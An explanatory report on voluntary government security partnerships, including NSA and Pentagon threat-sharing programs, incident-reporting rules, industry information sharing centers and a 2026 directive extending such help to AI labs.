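# Voluntary government security partnerships for AI labs and other developers of sensitive technology

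## Voluntary security partnerships and why governments offer them

In a voluntary security partnership, a firm gives a government information or access, or agrees to limit its own activities, in exchange for help with security. The firm may legally decline. Governments offer these partnerships mostly to industries whose technology foreign states want to steal or sabotage. In June 2026 the US president ordered federal agencies to offer them to companies that build advanced AI.

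A small American manufacturer illustrates the exchange. Its owner, whom the National Security Agency (NSA) identifies only as Mike T., employs between 8 and 32 people and makes critical components for national security systems. When he learned that his network had slight misconfigurations, he asked NSA for help. The agency, which collects foreign intelligence and defends sensitive US systems, enrolled him in a free filtering service that took 15 minutes to set up. Whenever a computer on his network looks up an internet address, the service checks it against lists of malicious addresses, including one from NSA, and blocks the connection if it finds a match. Each entry on these lists is a threat indicator, a technical trace of an attack that others can use to detect it. In return, NSA receives the lookup data and analyzes it to learn how foreign state hackers target defense contractors (NSA,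 2024). The service was handling 70 million lookups a day at the time.

Other firms have a closer relationship with the agency. NSA tells them what it has learned from foreign intelligence about the hackers targeting their industry, the firms look for those hackers on their own networks, and the two sides compare findings. NSA counted thousands of these exchanges in one year.

The government can also offer briefings on classified information, the security clearances people need to see it, tests of the firm's products, or legal protection for what the firm shares. The firm may give information, as Mike T. does with his lookups. Some firms give access, for instance to an unreleased AI model, and some delay a product or keep a research result to themselves.

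These partnerships are voluntary because a firm can refuse to join. Bailey Bickley, who led NSA's work with defense contractors, described the agency's partnerships to ClearanceJobs as "entirely voluntary." No contract or act of Congress obliges a company to join, and each partner signs a non-disclosure agreement with NSA that covers what the two share. Refusing can still hurt a firm, and how much varies greatly between arrangements.

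### The US agencies

Most of the American arrangements run through five bodies. NSA is part of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and NSA's director also heads the military's Cyber Command. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends most civilian federal networks and coordinates security guidance for 16 critical sectors of the economy. The FBI leads investigations of computer intrusions. These descriptions follow *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. The Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) runs an information-sharing program for military contractors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, makes voluntary agreements with AI developers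 and leads the government's unclassified tests of their models.

The federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the change more aspirational than accurate. CAISI's official page now calls it NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. The older names remain common in the press.

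The five are not equally strong. By June 2026, according to Horizon, CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA had no visible part in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). NSA's role has grown over the same period, so an AI company that wants the government's help is increasingly likely to get it from an intelligence agency.

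### From free choice to legal duty

A firm may enter an arrangement with a government by free choice, as a condition of a contract, under informal pressure or because the law requires it. Each of these is harder to refuse than the one before.

NSA's filtering service is a free choice. A contractor can ignore it, buy a commercial filter or do nothing, and keep its contracts.

The same contractor has no choice about reporting a break-in, because a standard clause in defense contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires firms to report cyber incidents. DC3's *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview* lists what goes into a report, including the attackers' technique, whether they succeeded, and a chronological account with any indicators of compromise. A firm can avoid this duty only by giving up the work, which is difficult for a company with one large customer.

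Informal pressure can work without a contract clause or statute. Officials make a request, and the firm has to guess the consequences of refusing. In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls, which Trump described as "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Two weeks later the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, weak corrective measures or any refusal to accept responsibility. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the group's first official meeting that week did not discuss new laws or rules. One of its leaders was to build a system for labs to give the government early warning of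 breaches, hacks and other problems. Labs have no rule to comply with and no definition of "delayed", but the leaders' warning gives them strong reason to report quickly.

Developers have no right to refuse a legal duty. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, the laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to limit foreign access to one AI model. Horizon's guide treated this as a departure because the department had previously applied its AI controls mainly to chips and chipmaking equipment. Such rules can also affect the government. Parts of NSA temporarily lost the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model during an export control dispute between the company and the administration, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

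Strictly defined, a security partnership is voluntary if the firm may legally decline it, even under informal pressure. Contract conditions are a borderline case, because the firm may decline the contract but must meet its conditions once it has signed. Legal duties fall outside the definition.

The text that creates an arrangement does not settle where it falls on the scale between free choice and pressure. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up voluntary government testing of unreleased AI models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Yet VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that NSA's scrutiny was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He also reported that the administration had asked labs to pause some cryptography research, and that it was unclear whether all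 of them had. VandeHei named neither the models nor his sources in government, so his account is thin evidence of how often this happens. It does suggest that at least some people close to the testing see it as closer to pressure than to free choice.

### Why governments help

Governments have an economic reason to help firms with security, because the theft of a design harms others besides its owner. Suppose a design is worth $10 million to the firm that owns it, and its theft by a rival military would cost the rest of the country another $90 million in lost advantage. A security measure costing $1 million would cut the chance of theft by five percentage points. The measure is worth 5% of $10 million, or $500,000, to the firm, so a sensible manager would turn it down. But it is worth 5% of $100 million, or $5 million, to the country as a whole, which is five times its price.

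In general, let x be the firm's spending on security, p(x) the chance of theft at that level of spending, L the firm's own loss and H the harm to everyone else. The firm chooses x to minimize x + p(x)L, so it stops spending when the next dollar would reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar. The country would want the firm to minimize x + p(x)(L + H). If each extra dollar buys a little less protection than the one before, the country's preferred level of spending is always higher than the firm's, and the gap widens as H grows. H is small for a maker of garden furniture but may be many times L for the maker of a missile guidance part.

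A government can close the gap by compelling firms to spend more, by paying them to do so, or by supplying protection itself. Supplying protection is attractive when the government already has the main resource required. For example, once NSA has compiled a list of malicious addresses, giving it to one more contractor costs almost nothing. In NSA's 2024 account, Bickley said that the agency does not expect small suppliers to face a foreign state alone and that helping them is in its own interest.

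One objection to free help is that a firm may use it in place of protection it would otherwise have bought. Mike T. praised the NSA service as "one less expense". If he would otherwise have bought an equivalent filter, the country gained little beyond the data, but if he would have gone without one, it gained the full benefit. His case comes from NSA's own publicity and doesn't show which outcome is typical. Another weakness of voluntary help is that the firms with the worst security may never ask for it.

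Governments also help firms because each has information the other lacks. NSA intercepts communications abroad, while a company watches its own network. "We only see part of the picture," said Morgan Adamski, then chief of NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. DVIDS's *Sharing Intelligence Helps Contractors Strengthen Cyber Defenses* (2011) describes a 2011 pilot program in which the Pentagon shared classified threat intelligence with contractors or their internet providers. Information has also moved the other way. According to ExecutiveGov, NSA's private partners flagged the behavior of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, before the United States and its allies published a warning about it. The hackers were using "living off the land" methods, which rely on tools already present in the victim's system and so leave little for an outside agency to detect.

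A third motive is that governments want the technology for themselves. Tim Kosiba, NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that "we want access to all the models". Defense One, citing *The New York Times*, reported that NSA was experimentally using a version of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to evaluate how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The agency that offers to protect AI labs is therefore also a customer with an interest in how well their models can attack.

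### Why these firms are targets

Weapons makers are the oldest case. Foreign states steal their designs to build up their own armed forces and save the cost of research. Small suppliers are easier targets because many hold sensitive military information without the staff to defend it. They make up about 70% of the US defense supply chain, by the NSA's count.

Attacks on energy systems are often aimed at sabotage. In February 2024 the US government and its partners warned that Chinese state hackers had kept access to the networks of some American infrastructure operators for years. According to NSA, the hackers wanted to be in position for disruptive or destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. An electricity company with no secrets worth stealing may still be a target because a blackout would hurt the country that depends on it, and in that case H is almost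 the whole loss.

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so other countries cannot easily buy the knowledge chipmakers hold and may try to steal it instead. Biotechnology firms work with methods that can be used for medicine or weapons, and these may be worth stealing for either purpose.

AI labs combine several of these attractions. A lab's work produces a set of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief who steals the drawings for a jet engine still needs a factory, while one who steals weights needs only computers powerful enough to run them. Rivals can also copy part of a model's ability without breaking in, by asking it large numbers of questions and training their own system on the answers, a technique called distillation. Some models are also dangerous in themselves.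 Anthropic withheld the first Mythos from public release because the model could find and exploit software flaws that nobody had yet discovered. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials similarly feared China might steal the labs' research results to help it break encryption.

### The June 2026 directive

President Trump applied this reasoning to AI on June 5, 2026, in a directive to the national security agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The text is public, although Trump also ordered a classified annex. Press coverage highlighted its call for "deep, proactive partnerships with industry". In context, the agencies are to maintain these partnerships so that people who work in national security can use the most advanced AI models "without delay". AI labs are the sellers in this passage, which does not mention their own security.

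The contract terms reflect the same concern with supply. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American troops depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump told the heads of the relevant agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year on grounds that include sharing threat intelligence. A lab could therefore lose its sales to the military but continue to exchange warnings about hackers with the military.

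Section 4(c) covers help for the labs themselves. It gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of NSA 120 days, until early October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation. The section offers threat intelligence, joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, help with vetting personnel, better physical and digital security for data centers, and joint security research that companies could not do alone. It names nothing specific that companies should provide in return. Companies cannot enforce the offer because the directive creates no rights against the government. The work also depends on available funds. In August Kosiba said that NSA was having many conversations with the leading developers, but he did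 not identify them.

The last item on the list is technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners", the government's term for military contractors. NSA's existing free services are open to any company with defense contracts or access to non-public defense information. The directive made support modeled on the contractor program available to labs that have neither and were previously ineligible.

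## Threat sharing between the Pentagon and its contractors

Two organizations already give military contractors the support that the June directive offers to AI labs. DC3 runs the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program, in which companies exchange threat information with the Defense Department and, through DC3, with each other. NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center provides the filtering service that Mike T. uses, and it also exchanges intelligence with other firms.

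### Joining the program

A defense contractor or subcontractor can join DC3's program if it runs a computer system that holds covered defense information. This is unclassified information that still needs protection, such as engineering drawings or source code with a military use. Either the department supplies it or the contractor produces it while doing the work. The definition comes from the program's governing regulation, 32 CFR part 236, *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (eCFR, 2015).

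According to *DOD's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program* (2024), a Department of Defense guide for applicants, a company applies online with a digital certificate that proves its identity. The department checks that the company has an active contract, handles protected information and has a US citizen to act on its behalf. The company then signs non-disclosure agreements and a standard contract called the Framework Agreement, and the department countersigns. The only cost of joining is the certificate, at a few hundred dollars, according to Host's *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (2026).

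Companies cannot read the Framework Agreement until the Department of Defense has verified them. When the department revised the program's rules (Department of Defense, 2024), one commenter asked it to publish the agreement so that firms could judge beforehand whether they could meet the terms. The department pointed to its public fact sheets and continued to show the agreement only to verified companies.

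Either side can leave at any time, but a company that leaves must still protect what it learned. Membership is not supposed to help or hurt a company when it competes for contracts.

### What the two sides exchange

The regulation encourages members to share any threat indicator that might help the government or other contractors, but it sets no minimum. For example, if a maker of sonar parts discovers that an employee opened an infected email attachment, the company can send DC3 the attachment, the sender's address and the address of the server that the malicious program contacted. Other contractors can then search their own networks for all of these without knowing which company the hackers attacked.

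Removing the company's name may not hide its identity. If only one firm in Ohio makes sonar parts for a particular submarine, a warning that mentions the state and the submarine would reveal the victim. The regulation therefore protects any combination of details that someone could trace to a company, including descriptions of its programs and the locations of its plants. Companies mark these details as far as they can, and DC3 leaves them out of the warnings it sends to other members.

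DC3 sends members analyses of malicious software, profiles of hacking groups and advice on repairs. Some of this information reaches members before the public learns of the threat, according to Terry Kalka, who directs the DC3 unit that runs the program. Members can read the reports on a web platform or load the data into their own security software. DC3 also offers free services. Vetted researchers probe a company's internet-facing systems for weaknesses, analysts examine its firewall logs, and DC3 can monitor activity on its network. A company with a Secret facility clearance and approved secure equipment can also receive classified reports.

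Members do not have to use any of this information, and they use it at their own risk and expense. They may share it only with US citizens in their company who need it, and they may not sell it or build it into a product. The department can grant exceptions, for instance to let a company show a report to a foreign employee or an outside security firm.

Kalka told Host that sharing threat data anonymously has built trust with members. The anonymity protects companies mainly from each other. The Pentagon can pass identifying details to criminal and counterintelligence investigators, and to organizations whose work the information may affect, although it must try to minimize such details. Private employees also handle the data. Under a 2022 award worth up to $563 million, a subsidiary of the contractor Peraton supplies much of DC3's labor. Support contractors must accept non-disclosure terms,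 and a company that reported an incident can sue them for breaking those terms.

### Who takes part

The Department of Defense opened the program by rule in May 2012 and has widened it twice since. The estimates below come from the department.

| Year of rule | Who could join | Estimated number eligible |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Contractors cleared for classified work and able to store classified information | 2,650 |
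| 2015 | All contractors cleared for classified work | 8,500, rising to 12,000 by 2022 |
| 2024 | All contractors whose own systems hold covered defense information | 80,000 |

The pressure to widen the program came partly from companies that could not join. Annual applications rose from 80 in 2016 to 266 in 2022, and the share from ineligible firms rose from 10% to 45%. The department also worried that hackers could reach military information through smaller contractors.

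Membership has stayed far below the department's forecast. Officials expected about 10% of the 80,000 eligible firms, or 8,000, to apply. The program had about 1,000 members when the department published the rule in March 2024 and 1,300 in May 2026, after a brief pause in admissions. That is less than 2% of the eligible firms. The real share is probably higher, because 80,000 is an upper limit on the number of firms with the reporting clause in their contracts, and some of those never receive protected information. But most of the small suppliers that the 2024 rule was meant to bring in are still not members. One likely reason is that a list of malicious addresses helps only a company with someone to act on it. DC3 is recruiting again, offering round-the-clock help with reporting and analyzing incidents.

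### NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

NSA opened its center around 2020 and has recruited security companies as well as weapons suppliers. By September 2024 more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies had joined, according to The Washington Times (2024). These companies extend the agency's reach, because a fix to one product protects every customer who installs it, including contractors that have never contacted NSA.

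Jami Wise, deputy chief of NSA's China Strategy Center, described a case in which NSA knew that hackers were targeting a particular capability sold by one of the center's partners. The agency bought one of the devices for its experts to examine and meanwhile worked with four companies to reduce the danger. The exchange began with NSA's knowledge of the hackers' plans, whereas DC3's program mostly passes on what contractors have already found.

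Kristina Walter, then head of the center, said that its work with companies had no part in American offensive cyber operations. She also said that helping NSA did not expose partners to extra attacks, because foreign hackers were targeting them anyway. Walter had an interest in recruiting partners when she gave these assurances. She was also forming a smaller group of partnerships with leading AI companies, which she declined to name. NSA planned to warn these companies about foreign hackers who targeted or misused AI. The agency was therefore working with some labs almost two years before the June 2026 directive.

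NSA publishes counts of lookups and exchanges, which measure how much contractors use its services but not how many attacks would have succeeded without its help.

### How much the government's data adds

The best public evidence on that question comes from a Pentagon pilot that began in May 2011, in which internet providers used classified threat indicators to protect about 20 defense contractors. According to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the providers' two defenses were blocking connections from the contractors' networks to malicious internet domains and quarantining infected incoming e-mail. The NSA's indicators were mostly signatures, patterns that identify a known piece of malicious code. Because the providers ran the defenses, the government did not monitor the contractors' networks directly.

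About halfway through the 90-day test, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said it had already stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, as Donna Miles of the American Forces Press Service reported in August 2011. He added that it had revealed hundreds of signatures "we wouldn't previously have seen."

The department then commissioned an evaluation from Carnegie Mellon University, which it gave to Congress but did not publish, so the findings are public only through press accounts from January 2012. Participants detected 52 incidents of malicious activity during the test, only two of them through NSA's data, according to Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* (2012). In the early stages the signatures were "stale when deployed," according to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*. In many cases they failed to stop intrusions that the companies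 could not have blocked themselves.

Lynn's figure of hundreds and the evaluators' figure of two can both be accurate. Lynn counted attempted intrusions, and one hacking campaign can produce many attempts. His figure also included attacks that the contractors' own defenses might have caught. The evaluators' count is a better guide to what the government's data added, but it is small. If the 52 incidents were a random sample, the true share attributable to that data could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody detected.

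The test covered fewer than two dozen contractors, but the choice of participants matters more than the sample size. They already had a close relationship with the Pentagon, and most probably had competent security teams. The researchers found that the measures could particularly benefit companies with less mature defenses. The same data might have caught a larger share of the attacks on a firm like Mike T.'s, but the press accounts give no separate figure for weaker companies.

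Representative James Langevin, a founder of the Congressional Cybersecurity Caucus, concluded that signatures alone would never be enough. A signature works only against code that someone has already identified, so a hacker can get past it by changing the code. The government still expanded the effort. The Department of Homeland Security took over contact with the internet providers, and the Pentagon continued to deal with the contractors.

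Later evidence is more favorable but less rigorous. Kalka told Host that 95% of DC3's threat data does not appear in commercial sources. Many of NSA's 2011 signatures were also new to the Pentagon, but they caught little. Unique indicators help a company only if they match what its attackers use. DC3's data has one advantage over the 2011 signatures, because part of it comes from recent attacks on similar companies. Kalka also said DC3's monitoring had stopped malicious activity on members' networks, but he gave no count.

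The 2011 evaluation measured only the help companies got from the government. In the Volt Typhoon case, private partners gave the government information that it used to warn others. A company that joins for its own protection may benefit less from the program than the country does.

### From voluntary sharing to compulsory audits

When the Pentagon finished the first version of its voluntary program in October 2013, critics were already worried about companies' legal liability and about fairness, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Cyber Info Sharing Raises Privacy, Liability, Fairness Questions*. Two years later, in response to new laws from Congress, the Department of Defense made incident reporting mandatory in the same rule that opened the voluntary program to more companies. DC3 has handled both kinds of sharing since then, so the same analysts may receive an indicator that one company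 volunteered and a report that another had to file.

The mandatory rules apply when a hacker breaks into a contractor's system that holds covered defense information, or damages the contractor's ability to provide support that the military has designated as critical. The contractor must report the incident within 72 hours of discovering it. It must work out which computers, accounts and data the attacker compromised, and keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case the department wants them. It must also send any malicious software it isolates to DC3. The department can demand access to equipment for its own forensic analysis. Subcontractors must report directly to the department and give the report number to the company that hired them.

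Companies have less control over a mandatory report than over information they volunteer. The regulation treats the report as the department's information, which officials may use for any lawful government purpose. A company that leaves the voluntary program still has a duty to report.

Contractors report break-ins to the department after they happen. Congress also wanted proof that contractors were protecting their systems, so in the defense bill for fiscal year 2020 it told the department to develop a single framework for their security. The result was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether companies follow security rules that already apply to them. The department issued an interim contract rule in September 2020 and announced a revised version of the program, CMMC 2.0, in November 2021 (Department of Defense, 2024). It finalized the program in October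 2024, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026).

In CMMC's first phase, most companies assess themselves. The second phase was due to start on November 10, 2026, and would have required contractors that handle protected unclassified information to pass an assessment by a private firm approved by the department. The department suspended that phase on July 13. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said there were too few assessors to finish in time and that compliance costs were prohibitive, especially for small businesses (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*).

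The Small Business Administration estimated that certification can cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). That would be more than $18,000 per employee for a company the size of Mike T.'s, with at most 32 employees. The estimate is an upper bound from an agency that represents small businesses, and most firms would probably pay less. Still, a supplier with one modest defense contract could reasonably give it up, and the Pentagon would then lose both the supplier and the audit.

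The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That support is unsurprising, since these companies would have paid for the audits. Davies also criticized the design because an assessment records a company's security at a single moment. In late October the reform task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The second phase was still paused that fall, according to *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security vendor Hive Systems.

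The first phase, the 72-hour reports and the underlying security rules remain in force. The department is relying on self-assessments and its own evaluations during the pause. Contractors' duties have grown a great deal since 2012, but the suspension shows that the government can scale them back when they cost too much.

### Whether an AI lab could join

An AI lab that sells to the Pentagon counts as a contractor. The regulation covers any type of agreement to provide research, supplies or services, including the flexible "other transaction" agreements that the military often uses with technology companies. Kalka also describes firms that do not usually sell to the military as eligible members.

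The harder condition for a lab to meet is that its own systems must hold covered defense information. If the military ran a lab's model on government computers and never sent the lab any protected data, the lab probably could not join the threat-sharing program, and it would not have to report break-ins under these rules. If the lab's engineers instead used controlled technical data to adapt the model on the lab's own servers, the lab could join and would have to report break-ins on those servers. It would also have to extend the reporting duty to any subcontractor whose systems handled the data, and its contract might require a CMMC self-assessment.

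These rules may not cover a lab's most valuable asset, its model weights. Weights developed for commercial customers are not covered defense information merely because the Pentagon buys access to the model. If hackers copied them from a research cluster that held no defense data, the 72-hour rule would not ordinarily require the lab to report the theft, though a lab in the program could do so voluntarily.

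The program also limits how a lab could use the government's threat information. By default, members may use it only on US-based systems that hold covered defense information or provide critical military support. A lab would need written permission to use DC3's data to defend a separate cluster that held its model weights. It would also need permission to show the data to a foreign member of its security team. Training a commercial security product on the data would probably violate the ban on building the data into products.

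These restrictions make sense for contractors because the program exists to protect the military's information, but the June 2026 directive aims to protect the labs' own technology. As of that month, labs without defense contracts were still ineligible under the regulation, so the government would have to change the rules or use a separate agreement to give them similar help.

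## Information sharing centers run by industries

Most American companies hold no defense information, so they cannot join the Pentagon's threat-sharing program. Many belong instead to an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership organization that firms in an industry use to exchange threat information. Banks, hospitals and water companies each have their own. The government encouraged industries to create these centers and sends them some intelligence, but the members generally pay for them and decide what to share.

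The model for these centers dates from May 1998, when President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63. Private companies owned most of the country's banks, telephone networks and power lines, so federal officials relied on those companies to tell them about attacks. Clinton told officials to encourage the owners to set up a center that would collect reports, remove details that identified the victims and pass the results to industry and government. He left the design to the companies, and none had to take part. Each industry instead formed its own center, starting with financial firms in 1999.

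An industry can also form a center before the government considers it critical. Space was not one of the 16 critical sectors when satellite companies and their suppliers founded the Space ISAC in 2019. Visner (2026) told a House subcommittee that the center's members regard space systems as critical.

### How a center handles a report

Members pay annual dues, and the financial industry's center, FS-ISAC, charges large firms more than small ones. The dues pay for a secure platform and for analysts who check what members send, combine related reports and write warnings. This gives a small bank with one security employee the help of a team it could not afford alone.

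A bank that reports an attack also reveals a weakness that customers, regulators or rivals could hold against it. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's center, therefore lets members submit reports anonymously. DC3, the Pentagon's cyber crime center, also hides a victim's name from other companies, but the Pentagon knows who reported. A bank can report an attack to FS-ISAC without telling any government agency, unless a law separately requires it to notify one.

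The sender also decides how far a report may travel, using a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who received it, such as those in a meeting |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
| Amber | The same people, plus clients who need it to protect themselves |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
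| Clear | Anyone |

The labels are a convention with no legal force of their own. They work because a member that ignores one may lose the other members' trust or its membership.

Suppose a regional bank notices that a computer in its payments department contacts an unfamiliar server every ten minutes, even at night. The security staff find a malicious program on the computer. They anonymously send FS-ISAC the server's address and the program's digital fingerprint, a short code that identifies that exact file, with an Amber label.

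An analyst first checks whether the server also hosts ordinary websites, because blocking a shared server would cut members off from harmless pages. It doesn't, so the analyst sends the two indicators to all members, and many load them straight into their security software. A credit union searches its records and finds that one of its computers contacted the server a week earlier. Its staff examine their copy of the program, discover that it steals saved passwords, and report back. The first bank had missed this and now knows to change its passwords. With the bank's permission, the analyst relabels the warning Green and passes it to the centers of other industries.

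All this has to happen quickly, because the hackers can rent a new server in minutes.

### The electricity center

In the bank's case, someone had to notice the attack before anyone could share information about it. The electricity industry's center, E-ISAC, runs the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), which removes this step for the utilities that join.

A participating utility installs a sensor where its network meets the internet. The sensor sends encrypted data about the traffic to the Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where government analysts compare it with classified intelligence about foreign hackers. If they find a match, the utility gets a warning that it can act on without seeing the classified source. When new intelligence arrives, the analysts can also search older traffic for hackers who went unnoticed at the time.

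The 2011 Pentagon pilot gave classified signatures to internet providers so that they could protect contractors. CRISP instead keeps classified information inside the government, but the utilities have to give the government a continuous view of their traffic.

The Energy Department has said that the participating utilities serve more than 75% of electricity customers in the continental United States. The share of utilities that take part is lower, because the largest of the country's roughly 3,000 utilities serve most of the customers. Coverage can therefore look high even if a large majority of small utilities do not participate. The sensors also monitor only the edge of a network, and hackers like Volt Typhoon do much of their work inside it, where the sensors cannot detect them.

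Unusually for an information sharing center, the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes and enforces the industry's reliability rules and can penalize utilities that break them. A utility might hesitate to admit a security lapse to an organization with that power, so the corporation bars the center's staff from reporting possible violations to its enforcement staff. Utilities fund the center through the corporation's general charges, whether or not they use it.

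### What audits of automated sharing found

Since 2016 CISA has run a free system, Automated Indicator Sharing, that lets companies, governments and ISACs exchange threat indicators directly between their computers. The 2015 sharing law that created the legal basis for this exchange also required regular audits, so the public knows more about this system's performance than about any ISAC's.

The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) reported in 2024 that the number of shared indicators had fallen by 93% in two years, according to The Record. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives yearly counts through 2024 that show the same fall.

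| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

One federal agency caused most of the 93% fall. It had shared about 9 million indicators but stopped in 2022 because of security concerns that the auditors did not specify. The fall is therefore weak evidence that companies lost interest in sharing. Better evidence is that the number of non-federal participants fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024.

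The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and shared indicators from its customers. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. Without it, the 2024 total would have been roughly 1.5 million, not far above the 2023 total.

The system costs about $1 million a month to run, or about $114,000 a year per participant, based on the 105 participants in 2024. That is roughly the salary of one security analyst. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their opinions, and 10 replied, all private companies. The companies the auditors interviewed called the system useful, but satisfied users may have been more willing to reply.

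The volume of shared information is also a poor measure of its quality. An earlier review, covering 2019 and 2020, found that the shared information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats," according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. The number of shared indicators rose from 4.6 million to 12.0 million between those two years. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended that the White House measure the results of threat sharing and that CISA assess whether the government's mix of sharing methods was the best one.

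### Why firms prefer to receive

Few participants contributed indicators, even when the automated system was growing. The most likely explanation is free riding, in which each member benefits from what others share and leaves the sharing to them.

In a hypothetical center with 500 banks, reporting an attack costs a bank $2,000 in staff time and legal review. It also carries a 1% chance of a leak that would cost the bank $300,000 in lost business, or $3,000 on average, for a total expected cost of $5,000. Each of the other 499 banks gains $20 on average, because the report has a small chance of preventing a large loss. Together they gain $9,980, about twice what the report costs, but the bank that sends it gets none of that benefit.

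If every bank sends one report, each pays $5,000 and receives $9,980 in benefits, for a net gain of $4,980. But a bank that sends no report while the others do gains the full $9,980. In general, with n members, a cost c to the sender and a benefit b to each other member, the members as a group gain from a report whenever (n − 1)b is greater than c, but the sender loses c. The same gap between private and shared benefit leads firms to spend too little on their own security.

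If anonymous submission cuts the chance of a damaging leak from 1% to 0.1%, the cost of a report falls from $5,000 to $2,300. That is still more than the sender gains, so anonymity alone will not persuade a purely self-interested bank to share. Dues ensure that even members who share nothing help pay for the analysts. But a center cannot easily punish a member for keeping quiet, since it doesn't know which attacks the member has hidden.

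Some firms share information because they expect useful replies, like the one the bank in the example received from the credit union. This works best in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly and notice who never contributes. Automatic collection also helps, because a utility with a CRISP sensor decides once to contribute and then shares data every day.

A few participants supply most indicators, but the rest are not necessarily free riding. A security company watches thousands of customers' networks, while a small water utility may see nothing new in a year. Free riding is a problem only when firms withhold information that others could use, which is hard to measure in an audit.

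### Sharing among AI developers

In January 2025, CISA published the government's first guide to information sharing in the AI industry, a "playbook" produced through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its program for planning with private companies. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems and what CISA may do with the reports. About 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries helped shape it in two practice exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. The companies that endorsed it in CISA's announcement were mostly security vendors, and none were among the largest AI labs.

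CISA promised to update the playbook regularly, but its ties with industry soon weakened. The agency lost staff and the advisory council that had given officials and infrastructure companies a framework for joint meetings since 2006. The Department of Homeland Security spent about a year on a replacement while the partnership suffered, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute (FDD (2026)). ExecutiveGov reported that CISA has since created a new set of councils.

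The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new center, the AI-ISAC, to share information about AI security threats across critical sectors. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with CAISI and the White House's national cyber director. It would be the first ISAC for a technology, since the others each serve an industry. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA told reporters that the plan for the center was still a draft memo with no launch date, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had and to balance government and industry leadership, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*.

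The information technology industry's center, IT-ISAC, opposes creating a separate center for AI threats. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argued that AI is one of many tools attackers use and that nobody has created a separate center for phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. Its members already discuss AI threats in their regular groups, and existing centers know how a threat affects their own industries. The government can already share any intelligence it has about AI attacks with those centers.

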